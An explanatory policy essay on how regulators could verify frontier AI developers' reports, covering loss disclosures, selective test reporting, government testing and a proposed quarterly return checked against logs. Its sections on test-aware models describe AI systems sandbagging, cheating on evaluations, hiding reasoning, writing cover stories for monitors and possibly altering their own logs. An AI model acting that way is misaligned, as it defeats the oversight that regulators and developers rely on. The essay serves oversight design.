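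Developers sometimes disclose internal use anyway. In August, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. An official could learn from this that the model existed and roughly what it did, but not how much use "heavily" meant, which systems the model could change, or how often it worked without supervision.

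### What outsiders calculated from OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI made a much more precise disclosure on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, after the first stage of training, predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

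To calculate the loss, a developer gives the model a text and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69. Small differences in loss may matter a great deal. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, that range corresponds to typical probabilities of only about 50 to 51 percent for the correct token.

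The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's code. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR that fitted two straight lines to the points. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.05 would take more than two years at the old rate and about four months at the new one. OpenAI also plotted an unreleased model, so readers could see some of the gap between its public and internal models on a numerical scale.

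The figures don't explain why progress sped up. A forum user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If that is right, the fast decline comes from a one-time catch-up and should slow. If AI is speeding up the research, the decline may well continue. Later figures would help distinguish these explanations, which is a good reason to collect them every quarter instead of relying on a single blog post.

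The acceleration could also be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test text was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right, but is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Outsiders can't settle either question without the text and the models, but an inspector could settle both by having OpenAI rerun the old models on a larger text.

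Loss also misses what models learn after pretraining, as the Claude Sonnet scores showed. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A government that tracked only loss would have missed some of OpenAI's fastest progress.

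Comparing companies is harder still. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve 12 days after OpenAI's, but Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, Davidmanheim explains, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two developers measure the same passage of 1,000 characters:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.200 |
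| Developer B | 320 | 0.65 | 208 | 0.208 |

Developer A's model predicts the passage better, even though Developer B's has a lower loss per token. An authority should therefore ask for loss per character on a text that it supplies, and keep that text secret between tests so that developers can't train on it.

A developer's reported loss would be less reliable if a law limited how low it could go. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim considers loss harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple. The authority should collect loss alongside capability test results, so that a model with excellent scores and a suspiciously high loss stands out.

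### Favourable tests

A developer can mislead a government without inventing results, because analysing the same data in different ways can give very different answers. From August to October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. A developer could have published the lowest figure to calm regulators or the highest to excite investors.

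The usual remedy is to choose the tests and the method of analysis before seeing the results. An authority could set a small core of tests that every developer runs in the same way, and let each developer add others. It could also ask for a list of all test runs and compare it with the developer's computing records. If a developer ran a hacking test 14 times and reported only four, it should have to explain why it left out the other ten.

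A summary can also leave out how close a result was. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI was speeding up the company's work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

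The public sentence was defensible, but readers could not tell from it that the estimate was so close to two. METR read the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A government form should therefore ask for the estimate and its range, not only whether a model has crossed a threshold.

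### Models that know they are being tested

Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Such a model could hide a dangerous ability or behave well only during the test. The developer would then unknowingly report a misleading result.

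When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. METR concluded that it probably was not, though the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, and its answers made METR more confident in the results, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

That method works less well if the written reasoning is unreliable. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. Pachocki also expects the main ways of auditing models to become less effective. Testers should still read the reasoning, but treat finding nothing wrong in it as weaker evidence than they would have in 2025.

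Inspectors can also check a model's test results against its everyday work, much as emissions measurements on ordinary roads exposed Volkswagen's cheating in lab tests. Suppose a model completes 30 percent of long coding jobs in a test but 70 percent of the jobs that employees give it. The employees' jobs may be easier, or people may be helping. To find out, inspectors could take 50 real jobs from the logs, rerun them in the test environment without any help, and have engineers score the original and rerun results by the same standard. If the model fails many jobs that it recently finished alone, it may be holding back in the test.

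### What government testers add

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models. They can give models from competing developers the same tests, and they have no product to sell. They can also draw on classified government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which a company may not be able to obtain legally. In 2025, the US center found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them.

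When the developer grants access voluntarily, it decides which version the testers get, for how long, and whether they can switch off the safeguards. Testers who have three days with a model in a chat window may conclude that it can't carry out a cyberattack, even if it could with better tools and a month of preparation. Their report should include the same details as the developer's own and list any access they requested but didn't get. The British institute can't report on a model if the developer declines to share it, as happened in 2026. The EU's AI Office has a legal power to test models, so it depends less on developers' cooperation.

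METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a cooperative company may still hold back. METR examined internal test results, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, but it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

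METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. Government testers should insist on at least the same right. Without it, readers can't tell which conclusions rest on published data and which they have to take on trust.

An examination this thorough needs only a few skilled people. METR used the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for about 11 weeks and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Examining eight frontier developers this way once a year would take about 220 person-weeks, or roughly five full-time staff, though recruiting them may be harder than funding their salaries.

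In September, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes independent audits. The accord is voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). It could make access for auditors more common, but a company that signed can still refuse an auditor.

### A quarterly return on internal use

Before they arrive, inspectors and testers need to know which AI systems a developer is running internally. Developers could provide this information in a short quarterly report.

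| Entry | What the developer states | Can an inspector check it against logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Models running | Each model in regular use, a digital fingerprint of its weights, and the date staff began using it | Yes, against records of what the servers loaded |
| Tasks | The share of use that goes to coding, running experiments, generating training data and other work | Partly, by sorting a random sample of sessions |
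| Permissions | Which systems each model can read or change, and what it can do without a person's approval | Yes, against access settings and their history |
| Amount of use | Chip-hours, tokens and agent sessions for each model | Yes, against job records and suppliers' bills |
| Test results | Scores on the core tests, with all the details a comparable report needs, and loss per character | Partly, since logs show the runs but not whether the developer tried hard enough |
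| Changes since the last return | New or retrained models, wider permissions, and changes to monitoring | Yes for what changed and when, but not for why |

The return needs a cutoff for which models to list, because Anthropic says it routinely trains many exploratory versions of its models. A developer could list any model that accounts for more than 1 percent of its internal use, plus any model that outperforms its best public model on a core test. The second rule matters because a very capable model could do damage in a single session.

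Suppose a developer reports 10 million chip-hours of internal use in a quarter, 7 million by a model on sale and 3 million by an unreleased one. The job records show 11 million, and the extra million was used by a third model. The developer calls that model an experiment, but it accounts for 9 percent of internal use and the logs show 200 employees giving it work every day, so the developer should have listed it. An inspector could find this without reading any of the employees' conversations with the model.

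A developer should tell the authority within a few days if it lets a model approve its own changes to the company's code or turns off the monitoring of its agents, because three months is too long to wait for this information. It can report everything else quarterly.

Logs are good evidence only if nobody can change them undetected. AI agents write much of the software at a frontier developer, possibly including the software that records what they do. The developer should keep a second copy of the logs where its agents can't alter or delete it, and inspectors should compare a few entries between the two copies.

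### Trust, secrecy and box-ticking

SB 53 is based on "trust but verify", an approach Bommasani and colleagues first outlined for California in 2025. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* warns against committing too early to rules that may prove wrong, which is a strong argument for letting developers design many of their own tests. If officials fixed every test today, they would probably have to replace most of them within a year.

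But California law relies much more on trusting AI firms than on checking what they report. SB 53 gives no official an express right to test a model or read its logs. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, calls "mere transparency" insufficient. Even *Trust but Verify*, which is more favourable to the law, recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models. A mandatory report that inspectors can check would be a modest first step.

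As with computing records, developers' strongest objection is about secrecy. That is a good reason to keep most of each report from the public, but not from a regulator. The regulator could publish a few figures after a delay, such as the total number of unreleased models in use across all developers.

Besides helping a rival, a leak could help a spy or a criminal, since a list of which models can change which systems would show them where to attack. The authority can avoid holding the most dangerous details by collecting only broad categories of permission, such as "can change training code", and having inspectors read the exact settings at the developer's office. Some risk would remain, so the authority should have to meet security standards at least as strict as the developers' before it collects anything.

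The return is most likely to fail because developers fill it in without care. If nobody checks the answers, the developer will eventually give the form to someone who copies last quarter's entries. The authority can make this harder by asking for numbers, choosing two entries at random each quarter, and requiring the developer to supply the records behind them within a week. It should also drop any question whose answers have never led an official to act.
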